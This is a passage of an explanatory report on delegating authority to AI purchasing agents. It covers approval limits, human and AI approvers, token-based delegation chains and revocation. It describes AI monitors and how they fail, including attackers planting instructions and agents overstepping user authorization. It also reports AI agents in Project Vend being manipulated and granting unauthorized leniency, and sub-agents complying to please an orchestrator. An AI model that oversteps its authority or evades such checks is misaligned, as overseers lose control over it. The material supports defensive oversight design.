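The gearbox request first reaches the operations manager, but the manager's limit in ACC's sample matrix is also $5,000, so the subsidiary's chief executive has to approve the order. If the ordering system accepted the manager's approval, it would in effect raise the manager's limit to $7,200. The system therefore has to check the amount against both the agent's limit and the approver's.

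There also has to be a way to verify that the approver's reply is genuine. According to Rijo, an agent at PubMatic, an advertising technology company, stops when it exceeds its authority and notifies an approver, who logs in with a one-time passcode. The reply should go straight to the ordering system, because an agent relaying it could misread it or make it up.

An approver can also attach conditions to an approval. In the Ad Context Protocol's example of a $25,000 television purchase, the approver agrees but requires weekly delivery reports. The protocol's software documentation, *Module adcp.types.generated_poc.governance.check_governance_response*, requires an agent to submit the adjusted purchase for another check before going ahead. An approval can also have an expiry time. Without one, the agent could use December's approval to buy a gearbox in March, after the factory had repaired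 the old one.

If nobody answers, the safe default is to keep holding the order, as IAB Tech Lab's software does with advertising bookings. But a factory that needs the gearbox loses money every hour it waits. The firm could send the request to a deputy after an hour and cancel it after a day, as long as silence never counts as approval. No settled standard covers any of this. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes one, but it is an individual's draft with no formal standing.

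### What the approver sees

A message that reads "Gearbox, $7,200, urgent" gives the chief executive too little information to judge the purchase and little reason to refuse it. The chief executive needs the manager's original request, the exact order, the value of the whole contract, the month's spending so far and the other quotes. Most of this should come from the firm's records, because the agent's summary may leave out facts that count against its proposal.

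Anthropic applied this idea in Claude Code's auto mode, where a second AI model decides whether risky actions may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but none of the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the approver to make a bad decision, and it removes the results of earlier actions because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. When Anthropic put both back, the approver did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had authorized.

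The approver loses some useful information this way. It can't tell, for instance, whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it. A person approving the gearbox would want to know that the old one had failed, so the system could attach the maintenance report instead of the agent's account of the failure.

Sub-agents make it harder to see what the user authorized. The orchestrator's instruction looks to a sub-agent like a request from the user, so everything in it appears authorized. Anthropic checks the task when the orchestrator hands it over, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator.

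### Formal and real authority

An approver with the right to refuse may still not control the decision. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information. A boss who knows little about a proposal will usually accept it, because any alternative the boss picked might be worse.

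Their model has a principal with the right to decide and an agent who looks for projects. When the principal keeps that right, her expected payoff is:

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

B is the value of the principal's best option, and E is the probability that she learns enough to choose it herself. If she doesn't, there is a probability *e* that the agent has found a proposal, and she accepts it. The agent's favourite option gives her, on average, a share α of B. The last term, g(E), is the disutility of her effort to become informed.

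Suppose the best decision on a request is worth $1,000 to the firm, and the purchasing agent always has a proposal, worth on average 90% of the best option. If the manager approves without looking, the firm gets $900. A full investigation raises that to $1,000, so it is worth $100 before subtracting the manager's time. If the agent's proposals average 99% of the best option, an investigation is worth only $10. In the model, approvers therefore check less as agents improve, and most approvals confirm the agent's choice.

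Automatic approval is reasonable in this example because the example uses averages. If one request in a hundred came from an attacker and would cost the firm $50,000, the average loss from attacks alone would be $500 a request, enough to justify much more checking. But an approver who has seen 99 harmless requests would have seen little sign of that risk.

Loose supervision also has a benefit in the model that may not carry over to AI. A subordinate who expects the boss to overrule fewer proposals has more reason to look for good ones. Aghion and Tirole find that a firm of optimal size always overloads its managers somewhat, which keeps them from interfering too much. The purchasing agent has no career to advance and presumably searches just as hard under close supervision, so loosening it would reduce the manufacturer's control without increasing the agent's initiative.

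Urgency also moves real authority down the hierarchy. Aghion and Tirole note that directors who wait for a company's annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate. A chief executive who receives a gearbox request an hour before the production line stops is in much the same position.

### How often people approve

Programming agents provide the best data, because they often ask users for permission before running a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests; an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading them.

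Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

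The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about the damage. Anthropic also sells the automated check that did so well. But having less at stake doesn't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5% within sessions, which fits the fatigue that overload would cause.

Many users avoid the requests. In Anthropic's data, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let the agent proceed without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

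OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority let the company's Codex agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything a Python program can do.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. Some of them probably just want a different approach, but people still seem to pay more attention to one substantial decision than to a small one that follows dozens of others.

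### Attention and exposure

Suppose a large retailer's purchasing agents have big monthly budgets but a $5,000 limit per purchase, and they send 600 requests a day for approval of larger orders. If a person spends two minutes on each request, the reviews take 20 hours a day, which would occupy two and a half people for eight hours each without a break.

The retailer could raise the limit or group the requests. Suppose 360 of the orders cost no more than $7,500 and another 150 cost between $7,500 and $10,000:

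| Arrangement | Decisions a day | Human time | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 limit | 600 | 20 hours | Nothing beyond the existing limit |
| $7,500 limit | 240 | 8 hours | Review of 360 orders, worth up to $2.7 million |
| $10,000 limit | 90 | 3 hours | Review of 510 orders, worth up to $4.2 million |
| $5,000 limit, groups of ten | 60 | 5 hours, at five minutes a group | Three-quarters of the time spent on each order |

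The first increase saves 12 hours and leaves up to $2.7 million of orders a day unreviewed, or $225,000 for each hour saved. The second saves only 5 more hours and leaves up to another $1.5 million unreviewed, or $300,000 for each hour saved. The retailer might therefore accept the first increase and reject the second. These amounts are upper limits on the possible losses, since most of the orders would be fine.

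The value of the 20 hours also depends on how many bad orders the reviewers catch. If 1% of the 600 orders were bad and the reviewers did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch about one of the six bad orders. Reviewers with fewer orders and more time for each could easily prevent more losses, even though more orders would go through without review.

Grouping works best when the requests are similar. Ten orders from one supplier on the same terms take little longer to read than one, and an approver who sees them together can notice that an agent has split up a large purchase. In a mixed group, the approver can miss one bad order among nine good ones. The approver could also review a plan for the week's purchases, and might give it some of the scrutiny that Claude Code users give to plans.

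Software can also review most requests first. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the agents' standing permissions, and a separate AI agent reviewed the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. The Codex agents then found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and asked the user in the other three. At two minutes a request, people would need 24 hours to review all 720, compared with six minutes for the three.

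### Lessons from human hierarchies

The retailer's 600 requests are a problem of span of control, the number of subordinates one manager can supervise. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea both to how many orchestrators a group of worker agents needs and to how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They don't give a number, because the right span depends on the task and on how the firm weighs cost against reliability. Supervising agents that order stationery should take less attention than supervising agents that sign leases.

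Even a manager with few enough subordinates may not hear about problems. The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop a junior pilot from correcting a captain. The gap can also lead the senior person to give incomplete instructions, assuming the junior already knows the rest. Tomašev and colleagues expect both problems among AI agents. A capable orchestrator may give a sub-agent a task too hard for it, and the sub-agent may go ahead anyway because AI models tend to follow instructions and please whoever gives them.

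They nevertheless recommend steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. More control from above makes sense for such tasks, but by their own account it could also make a sub-agent less likely to report that an instruction is wrong. A firm that tightens control should also let the sub-agent raise objections with someone other than the orchestrator.

An agent may rarely raise such objections if it has a wide zone of indifference, the range of instructions it carries out without question. Designers would have to build in what Tomašev and colleagues call "dynamic cognitive friction" for the agent to stop and ask about an ambiguous request. But each question uses the same scarce human attention as an approval. If each of the retailer's 600 orders produced one two-minute question, the workload would double to 40 hours.

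### A second signature

Firms often require more than one person to approve a large commitment, as ACC's matrix does for a $60,000 order. If two reviewers each miss one bad order in five and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in 25, but if the second signs because the first has, they still miss one in five.

Aghion and Tirole show why the second reviewer may not look closely. When several principals share the benefit of a decision, each gains less from checking it and can rely on the others to do so. Adding principals can then reduce total checking. It has the opposite effect if the burden of checking rises very steeply with one person's effort, because several people can divide the work.

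Reviewers with different interests have more reason to check a request themselves. For the gearbox, a maintenance engineer could confirm that the part fits, and the head of finance could confirm the price and the budget. Dividing the checks this way is close to segregation of duties, which a firm loses if one AI agent handles every step. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns about an agent that can create vendors, approve invoices and release payments under a single identity.

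Anthropic's experiment also shows that a tired human may add little to an automated check. Auto mode missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of those. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

### An AI manager in Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic tried having one AI agent approve another's commercial decisions (*Project Vend*, 2025). An agent called Claudius was running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It had lost money in the first phase of the experiment, partly by giving discounts to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner, Andon Labs, added an agent called Seymour Cash as chief executive. Seymour Cash set sales targets, discussed strategy with Claudius in a chat channel, and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed its approval.

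Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away fell by half. Seymour Cash also denied over 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. The shop had a rule against discounts, and the leniency largely shifted to refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Both cost the shop the whole sale, while a discount would have cost it only part.

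The manager also missed a legal problem. An employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. The two agents also sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence".

The shop did become profitable, but over the same period Anthropic also switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools for research and stock control, and told it to check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Anthropic considers those checks among the most effective changes and thinks the shop may have made money in spite of its AI chief executive. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so it had to ask a person before every purchase.

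One incident shows why a system should verify approvers independently of its agents. During a vote on what to call the chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague, Mihir. Someone then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The project's human overseers had to step in.

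### Whether an AI approver is independent

Anthropic attributes the failure partly to Seymour Cash and Claudius running on the same underlying model and sharing many of its blind spots. Such pairings are common in programming. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found 248,641 AI-written code changes on GitHub that had at least one AI review. For 208,145 of them, a reviewer was the same product as the author.

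The reviewers weren't obviously more lenient with their own product's work. Three of the four products with enough data left 58–65% more comments per change on average when reviewing their own code, although the differences were small or negligible by standard measures of effect size. Comment counts also don't show whether the reviewers found the serious errors.

How the approver receives the proposal seems to matter more than who is named as its author. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes. In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instruction when it judged the code in the same conversation where it had written it. This leniency largely disappeared when models judged the same action in a fresh conversation, and telling them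 they were the author didn't by itself bring it back.

A fresh conversation doesn't remove mistakes that come from the model itself, such as not knowing about the onion law. Using another developer's model may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about two percentage points. More accurate models shared more errors, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found.

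Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how much independent evidence a group of AI judges provides. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In the main test, ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones. Among leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between judges from different developers and 0.40 between judges from the same developer. At either level, two approvers would count as about 1.4 independent approvers. A leading model and a smaller open one had a correlation of only 0.07, so that pair would count as almost 1.9. But the smaller models were right only about two-thirds of the time, so they would raise many false alarms. The judges were choosing the better of two written answers, and the correlations might differ for purchases.

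An AI approver can still be useful without being fully independent. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90% of test cases in which an agent went too far on its own initiative and 99% of those in which an attacker tried to steal data or run code. Trębacz and colleagues credit the separation of roles. The main agent tries to finish the task and may treat a refusal as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and warn that it isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Anthropic's approver missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

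An AI approver with a fresh context and the manager's original request could reasonably screen the manufacturer's orders above $5,000, refusing bad ones and sending the rest to a person. Letting it approve orders up to $7,500 would be a bigger step. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes its reviewer as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the agent's own permissions stay the same. But in a firm, the power to approve those orders is a $7,500 signing limit, so the board would have to add the AI approver to the authority matrix.

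## Records that prove an agent's authority

When the packaging sub-agent orders $3,800 worth of cartons, the supplier may want proof that the sub-agent can commit the firm. An auditor may later want to know who gave it that authority. Firms keep letters and registers for their own use and issue certificates to outsiders. AI agents have counterparts for most of these documents, usually digitally signed tokens, but the standards for chains of several agents are unfinished.

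### How a firm records its delegations

At Emory University in Atlanta, only employees in specified roles who have documented authority may sign agreements. The university's *Contract Approval and Signature Authority* sets out a seven-step process for delegating that authority. Each unit identifies the roles that need authority, completes a delegation letter using a standard template and the university's authority matrix, and obtains the required signatures. It then sends the letter to the finance division for review and answers any questions. Delegates must complete training before January 1, 2027. The unit then reports any changes and confirms its delegations once a year. The finance division's review gives someone outside the unit a chance to notice a letter that grants more authority than the matrix allows.

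Letters are hard to search, so larger organisations also keep a register. UNOPS records the scope, geographical reach, conditions and effective period of each delegation in an electronic system open to all its staff. A delegation to an officer-in-charge, who stands in for an absent manager, has no effect until it is in the register. The new version of the system wasn't fully operational when UNOPS issued the policy in July, so in the meantime both the giver and the recipient of a sub-delegation have to keep their own records for some powers.

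A register can easily become out of date when the organisation changes. The University of Minnesota's *President's Delegations of Authority* attaches authority to a numbered position, so if a replacement gets a new position number, someone has to re-enter the sub-delegations. Specialists in each college keep written proof of every change for auditors. The colleges review their delegations at least once a year, and the compliance office checks monthly exception reports.

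### Proof for outsiders

An outsider usually can't search a firm's register. For a large transaction, the counterparty may therefore ask for a board resolution, a written record of the directors' decision. A resolution might approve a loan and authorise the finance director to sign the loan agreement. In an officer's certificate, the company secretary or another officer confirms that the copy of the resolution is accurate and still in force. The certificate may also include specimen signatures, which the counterparty can compare with those on the contract.

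A bank mandate specifies who may give the bank instructions for an account, up to what amount, and whether a payment needs two signatures. The bank keeps specimen signatures and checks later instructions against them.

A carton supplier probably wouldn't ask for any of this before accepting a $3,800 order, because the paperwork would cost more than the risk justifies. Software could make such checks cheap enough for small orders. An issuer signs a token with a private digital key, and the recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, which replaces the specimen signature. Any change to the token makes the signature invalid. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the private key, and that person may have stolen it.

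### Token exchange, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program use an online service with a token from an authorization server instead of the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines how a program can trade one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the standard as RFC 8693.

The standard distinguishes impersonation from delegation. If the purchasing agent impersonates the manager, the ordering system can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both of them. For the carton order, delegation could work like this:

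1. The manager signs in, and the server issues a token with the manager as its subject, or "sub". The token may include a "may_act" entry, which identifies the purchasing agent as eligible to act for the manager.
2. The purchasing agent sends the server the manager's token and a token that identifies itself. It also specifies the service it wants to use and the scope of access it needs.
3. The server validates both tokens and decides whether to allow the delegation. It can use the "may_act" entry for this.
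4. The server issues a new token. The manager is still the subject, and an "act" entry identifies the purchasing agent as the current actor.
5. The purchasing agent passes this token to the packaging sub-agent, which exchanges it in the same way. In the next token, the outer "act" entry identifies the sub-agent, and a second entry inside it identifies the purchasing agent.

The main contents of the final token would be:

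```
{
  "iss": "https://login.manufacturer.example",
  "aud": "https://orders.manufacturer.example",
  "sub": "operations-manager",
  "scope": "orders.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "packaging-sub-agent",
    "act": {
      "sub": "purchasing-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the system that should receive it. The earliest actor is the most deeply nested, so the chain runs from the manager to the purchasing agent and then to the packaging sub-agent. The token doesn't include the firm's own grant to the manager, which an auditor would have to look up in the firm's authority matrix.

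A "may_act" entry contains much less than a delegation letter. It identifies who may act but has no expiry date of its own, and any limits must be recorded elsewhere. It also describes only one party, so the purchasing agent would need a separate token for each of its four sub-agents or a server rule that covers them all.

### Recording a chain does not narrow it

The "act" entries show who took part, and a separate "scope" field determines what the token allows. Jones suggests using scope and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but the standard doesn't require each new token to be narrower than the last. The server could give the packaging sub-agent all of the purchasing agent's authority and the record of the chain would still be accurate, so a separate check is needed to make sure authority narrows at each step.

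An agent can also ask for more access than it needs in a single request. If the purchasing agent requests "read" and "write" access to the supplier catalogue and the ordering system, it is asking for both kinds of access to both systems. If it only needs to read the catalogue and write orders, it should make two requests. Even "orders.create" is broad, since it doesn't include the $4,000 limit on the sub-agent's orders. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points to newer specifications that could help. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions, and Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the context of an authorization along a chain and help ensure that authority narrows at each step.

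Under RFC 8693, the recipient can't use the earlier actors listed in a token to decide on access either. It may consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. If the manufacturer discovered that an attacker controlled the purchasing agent, an ordering system that follows the standard wouldn't refuse the packaging sub-agent's order just because the token lists the purchasing agent as an earlier actor.

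*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for keeping and checking the chain of actors across several token exchanges. Each workflow gets a permanent identifier. In the simpler version, recipients trust the authorization server's account of the chain. In the stronger version, each actor also signs proof of its own step. A recipient can sign an acknowledgment that it accepted responsibility for a hand-over, much as Emory's delegation process includes acknowledgments.

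The draft also lets a firm decide how much of the chain to disclose. The carton supplier might receive the whole chain, selected parts or only the packaging sub-agent's identity. Disclosing less protects the firm's privacy, but a supplier that wants to reject orders involving certain agents needs to know whether those agents took part.

### When the link to the user disappears

The chain can break when a sub-agent uses a tool under its own credential. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents may have independent credentials, and many tools accept any valid login. If the packaging sub-agent signs in to the ordering system with its own account, the system may record it as the buyer without any link to the manager. If it uses the manager's account instead, the record may not show that the sub-agent placed the order.

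| How the sub-agent connects | Who appears in the ordering system's log | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's password or an impersonation token | The manager | Both agents |
| The sub-agent's own credential | The packaging sub-agent | The manager and the purchasing agent |
| A delegation token with the full chain | All three | Nobody in the chain |

NIST reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work passwords, or run agents under their own accounts. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. It also warns against long-lived bearer tokens, because anyone who obtains one can use it. A safer token works only for a sender that can prove it has a particular private key.

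When a supplier's system won't accept a delegation token, the manufacturer could put the manager's request number on the order and keep the token in its own log. The manufacturer's auditors could later match the order to the token, but the supplier would still have no proof of the chain of delegation.

### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, gives sellers and payment companies more specific proof through signed digital documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a Payment Mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. If the agent will buy while the user is away, both start as "open" mandates, and the agent later produces "closed" versions for a specific purchase.

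For the cartons, the manager would approve two open mandates, one with conditions on the goods and the other with a budget and the permitted means of payment. The manager has to approve them on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls. Both mandates contain the buying agent's public key, so that another agent can't use them.

The agent then finds a supplier, which signs a checkout listing the cartons and the price. The agent signs closed mandates for that purchase, which contain a digital fingerprint of the checkout so that nobody can substitute a different order unnoticed. The payment credential provider checks the payment against the manager's conditions before releasing a credential, and the supplier checks the goods against them. Deterministic code must make these checks, even if a company uses AI elsewhere in the transaction. If the supplier can't tell whether the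 order meets the manager's conditions, it can require the manager to approve the purchase directly.

These mandates resemble an officer's certificate for a single transaction, with conditions a computer can check. The agent shares only the conditions each company needs, so the supplier doesn't have to learn the manager's full budget. AP2 also forbids the agent from approving different checkouts under the same open mandate. The payment provider should enforce that rule too, because AP2 treats an AI shopping agent as a potential attacker.

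The current version of the protocol (0.2) doesn't cover the manufacturer's whole chain because it excludes delegation from one shopping agent to another. The manager could sign mandates for the packaging sub-agent directly, or the purchasing agent could make the final purchase itself. Either way, the supplier would get valid mandates, but they would omit one of the two agents.

In a dispute, the mandates and their signed receipts are evidence of what the manager approved and what each company received. The companies still have to agree how long to keep these records and how to retrieve them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also suggests logging what an agent did, when and why, which could help show that a user authorized its actions. The think tank adds that payment protocols can show sellers the limits of an agent's authority, which may affect whether a purchase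 binds the buyer.

### The state of the standards

Work on AP2 has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops standards for secure sign-in. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. A second group, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is working on how users delegate actions to agents.

Part of the difficulty at the IETF is that there are too many proposals. *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) records a June 1 meeting of the IETF's OAuth group. One participant, George Fletcher, had used Claude to find and sort recent drafts about agents and delegation. Claude found 32 from the previous six months, including seven on how delegation should work. Fletcher argued that agents need something more capable than the "sub" and "act" token fields, and that audit was a gap. Another participant, Dick Hardt, said OAuth lacked the right foundation and pointed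 to three deployments of an alternative called AAuth. The chair said existing work would have priority over the new drafts.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) takes the more conservative approach of applying existing standards to agents. The draft, with contributors from companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, draws on OAuth and on the work of WIMSE, an IETF group that deals with the identity of running software. Minutes of a WIMSE meeting (IETF, 2026) show support for the draft, although one participant said it felt like a "shopping list of standards" and wanted a clearer account of how the standards fit together.

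Other drafts identify more specific gaps. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) finds no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) argues that current tokens suit a few hand-overs within one organisation but don't adequately verify longer chains across several organisations. All of these drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and none is an adopted standard like RFC 8693.

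NIST is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action, convey the intent behind that action and link it to a person's authorization. Their February paper lists existing standards that a demonstration project might use, including OAuth and SPIFFE, which gives software a cryptographic identity. The project would begin with agents inside a business, such as those in the manufacturer's internal chain, and leave for later outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a supplier's unfamiliar sales agent.

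The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk on November 10. The entry still describes the demonstration project as planned. The NCCoE, the NIST centre responsible for the project, offers a summary of the comments and invites more on its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI".) The centre has not yet published a draft project description.

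### Reconstructing the carton order

Suppose an auditor asks about the carton order in March. The ordering system's log should contain the token, which identifies the manager and both agents. The firm's register should show which grants were in force on the day of the order, and their limits. The auditor can then compare the order with each grant and with the month's spending up to that point. Bucci and Lu recommend recording what authority the agent asserted, under what conditions, and where in the chain the decision to act occurred. If the log contained only the final order, the auditor couldn't tell whether the sub-agent stayed within its authority.

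The evidence may be in several places. If an outside firm supplied the packaging sub-agent, that firm would have some of the records. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) point out in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that ordinary audit logs often record isolated events without consistently showing the delegation or the user's intent. In the system that Prasad and colleagues propose, each token follows only one path, so when the delegation branches, the auditor would have to combine several tokens to reconstruct what all four sub-agents did.

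The auditor also needs to know what led the sub-agent to place the order. Surapani and colleagues separate the delegation graph from a provenance graph, which shows where information came from and where it went. If the sub-agent chose its supplier because of an instruction hidden on a web page, the delegation graph could still be valid, and only the provenance graph would reveal the instruction's influence.

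Records of human approval have a similar weakness. A log can show that the manager clicked "allow" at 10:14, but not whether the manager read the request. NIST warns that reflexive approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

Non-repudiation means that a record is strong enough that no one can credibly deny an action or the authority behind it. According to Bucci and Lu, this depends on how an organisation creates, protects and keeps its records as well as on the technology. With good records, the manufacturer could show that the packaging sub-agent placed the order, that its authority came from the manager through the purchasing agent, and that $3,800 was within its limit.

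All of that could be true of the order for ordinary cartons, even though the export customer needed food-safe ones. The token would be valid, and so would a payment mandate if its conditions specified only cartons, price and delivery date. To find the mistake, the auditor would need both the manager's original request and the shortened version that the purchasing agent passed on.

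## Revocation

Suppose the operations manager leaves the manufacturer on Friday, December 11. The purchasing agent and its four sub-agents got their authority from the manager, so the firm has to decide whether that authority ends, continues or passes to someone else. Revocation means withdrawing authority before it expires. Organisations have several ways of doing this with staff, though some of their policies don't directly address authority that a departing employee granted to others. AI agents add another difficulty because they can keep working after their authority has ended.

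### How organisations end authority

The simplest method is to set an end date in advance. Emory University's sample *Delegation and Sub-Delegation Letter* has a space for one. If the space is blank, the delegation lasts until someone revokes it in writing. All of Emory's earlier letters expire on January 1, 2027, when new ones take effect, according to *Next Steps for CBOs*, a checklist for the university's schools and units.

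The United Nations carried out a similar reset in January 2019. Under its *Delegation of authority in the administration of the Staff Regulations and Rules* (2018), the Secretary-General cancelled almost all existing delegations under the staff and financial rules and issued new ones through an online portal. A reset removes forgotten delegations, because each one ends unless someone asks for it again.

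Emory's reset happens only once. The yearly confirmations that follow are weaker because, under the sample letter, missing one wouldn't end anyone's authority. A firm could be stricter with an AI agent by making its authority expire every month unless a person renews it.

Authority can also end when its holder changes jobs. UNOPS automatically revokes a delegation when the recipient moves to another position or leaves the organisation. Inger Andersen, head of the UN Environment Programme, set the same condition when she delegated authority to the head of the secretariat for CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species (*Notification of direct delegation of authority*, 2021). The University of California instead delegates to a position title, so a new holder doesn't need a new grant (*Components of and Approval Process for Presidential Delegations of Authority*).

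For express withdrawal, the University of Cambridge's *Delegated Authority form* (2020) asks for a description of the delegation and the date on which it ends. The person losing the authority signs to acknowledge the loss. If the form revokes a sub-delegation, the head of the institution must approve it too. The signature shows that the employee knew of the withdrawal and so no longer had actual authority. With an AI agent, the ordering system can refuse its orders whether or not the agent has received any notice. (A supplier that hasn't heard of the withdrawal may still be able to hold the firm to an order.)

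### Grants made by someone who has left

When the head of a United Nations department or office leaves, the delegations that person made stay in effect. The successor becomes accountable for them and can change or withdraw them. Under Purdue University's *Managing Delegations of Authority* (2014), a departing executive's delegations also remain until someone revokes or reassigns them. The Research Foundation for SUNY, which manages research funds for New York's state university system, has the same rule for the managers who run its operations on each campus in its *Delegation of Authority Policy* (2019). A deputy immediately takes on the departing manager's full authority during the vacancy.

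Other policies don't directly address whether a delegation survives the grantor's departure. UNOPS doesn't list the grantor's departure among the events that end a delegation, so a departing manager's grants appear to remain valid, although a change of manager requires a review. Emory's sample letter leads to the same result, since only an end date or a written revocation ends the delegation. At OIST, a research university in Okinawa, Japan, the *CEO/President's Delegation of Authority* makes all delegations void "upon the last date of employment", without specifying whose employment. The policy's preceding sentence is about who may receive authority, so the phrase probably refers to the recipient's employment.

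American lawyers disagree about whether a government official's delegation survives the official's departure. In August 1978, Attorney General Griffin Bell signed an order that let certain assistant attorneys general authorise applications for wiretaps. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General—Delegation of Authority—18 U.S.C. § 2516* concluded that the order remained valid after he resigned. *Offices and Administrative Delegations* (2024), a law review article, argues that under the US constitution a delegation has no effect while the delegator's office is vacant, because the delegate has no officer in whose name to act. Bell's case doesn't settle that point, since his successor had taken office and left the order in place.

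Grants of authority made just before a departure deserve particular scrutiny. Donald Devine signed a delegation on his last day as director of the US Office of Personnel Management. In response to a request from Congress in May 1985, GAO concluded that the delegation was "not legally appropriate". The statute required the deputy director to act as director during a vacancy. An AI agent could similarly create new sub-agents just before the firm shuts it down.

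The United Nations' rule works well when there is a successor. If the manufacturer let the purchasing agent's grants survive but appointed no successor, the sub-agents would keep buying with no manager answerable for them. Ending the grants at once might cause the factory to run out of cartons. The firm could let the grants continue for a week under the subsidiary's chief executive, then end any that the new manager hadn't confirmed.

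A manager can also lose part of their authority without leaving. When a United Nations head of department's authority changes, the head must adjust any sub-delegations to match. Suppose the manufacturer cuts the operations manager's limit from $5,000 to $3,000. Under a rule like this, the purchasing agent could still spend $5,000 until someone updated its grant. A system that checked the whole chain before each order would apply the lower limit immediately.

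### Cascading revocation

Database designers faced the same question in the 1970s. Griffiths and Wade (1976) described a scheme for System R, an IBM research database whose users could grant access to a table and allow recipients to grant it to others. When someone withdrew a grant, the system also withdrew all the later grants that depended on it, as if the first grant had never existed. In the manufacturer's case, this method, known as cascading revocation, would end the four sub-agents' authority as soon as the purchasing agent lost its own.

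Cascading is only one option. Hagström and colleagues (2001) classified revocations by three choices, which together give eight types:

- Propagation: does the withdrawal affect only the recipient, or also those to whom the recipient passed the authority?
- Dominance: does it also override grants of the same authority that the recipient has from others?
- Resilience: does it prevent someone else from granting the authority again later?

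The right combination depends on why the firm is withdrawing authority. If an attacker controls the packaging sub-agent, the firm would want to end every grant the sub-agent has, stop everything below it and prevent new grants. If the firm is only moving carton purchases to another agent, it can withdraw only that grant. The United Nations' rule for departing heads resembles revocation without propagation, because departing heads lose their authority but the people they delegated it to don't.

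### VERA's rule for shared agents

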